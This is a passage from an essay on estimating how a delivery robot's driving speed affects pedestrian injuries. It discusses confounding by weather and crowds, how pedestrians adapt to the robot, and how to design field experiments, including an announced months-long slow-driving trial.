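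This assumes that the agent receives a shared score after each trial and has tried the alternative. A robot that has always driven fast has no data for estimating the effect of driving slowly.

Even if the data include some slow mornings, a local estimate may not measure the effect the investigator wants to know. Suppose the robot records its speed and any injuries but not where people walk. If 20 per cent of walkers take the shortcut at either speed, harm averages 3.6 units on fast mornings and 0.4 on slow ones. The estimated effect of speed is 3.2 units, which is right for the average morning but far below the effect of 8 units in the accident. If everyone adapts to the robot's speed, the estimate is zero.

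Robots in service sometimes slow down because of rain, crowds or a weak battery, and an investigator could compare those mornings with the rest. The comparison is fair only if the mornings are otherwise alike. Suppose the robot drives slowly only in the rain, when wet ground and poor visibility raise the risk on the shortcut to 9 per cent. An investigator relying on the log would then side with the second critic and conclude that speed had added only 1 unit to an accident on a dry morning, although driving slowly that morning would have prevented 8 units.

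Fieldwork on delivery robots suggests that such differences are common. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes a business district where hurried pedestrians looking at their phones often nearly collided with the robots, while encounters in another neighbourhood of the same city were different. An office worker who ignored a robot at noon might pat it on the way back from lunch. Some shop owners stopped accepting robot orders when they were busy, so the robots' logs would underrepresent the busiest hours. An investigator can compare mornings with the same weather and crowds only if somebody recorded those conditions.

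### Field experiments

Choosing the robot's speed at random each morning would remove the effect of the weather, since fast and slow mornings would be equally wet on average. In principle, this would provide the strongest evidence available, but according to *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), experimental and field studies of pavement robots have taken place in controlled environments. In *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (2025), for example, the researchers stayed on a university campus and drove the robot by hand for safety and cost reasons. Such precautions can change the behaviour under study, as they did when pedestrians stepped in front of Soni and Fox's vehicle to test its safety operator.

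Randomizing the robot's speed might not fill in the missing row either. If the walker knows the robot will be fast on half the mornings, she keeps to the path every morning, and the experiment produces no data on the shortcut. If the experimenters don't tell her about the fast mornings, she may take the shortcut in front of a fast robot, which is how the accident happened.

A better experiment for this gap is to announce that the robot will drive slowly for several months, and to keep to it. The log already covers fast driving, and people who value the shortcut will start using it without being told to. In 100 crossings, the first critic predicts about 2 injuries and the second about 9, so the operator could stop early if injuries mounted up. The walkers would still be taking a chance, because they would accept 2 extra percentage points of injury risk for the shortcut but not 9, and they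 would know the true risk no better than the operator.

The end of the trial needs at least as much care as the beginning. By then, people will have learned that the robot is slow and that the shortcut is worth taking. If the operator goes back to driving fast before they all know, the conditions of the original accident will recur with many more people in the lane.
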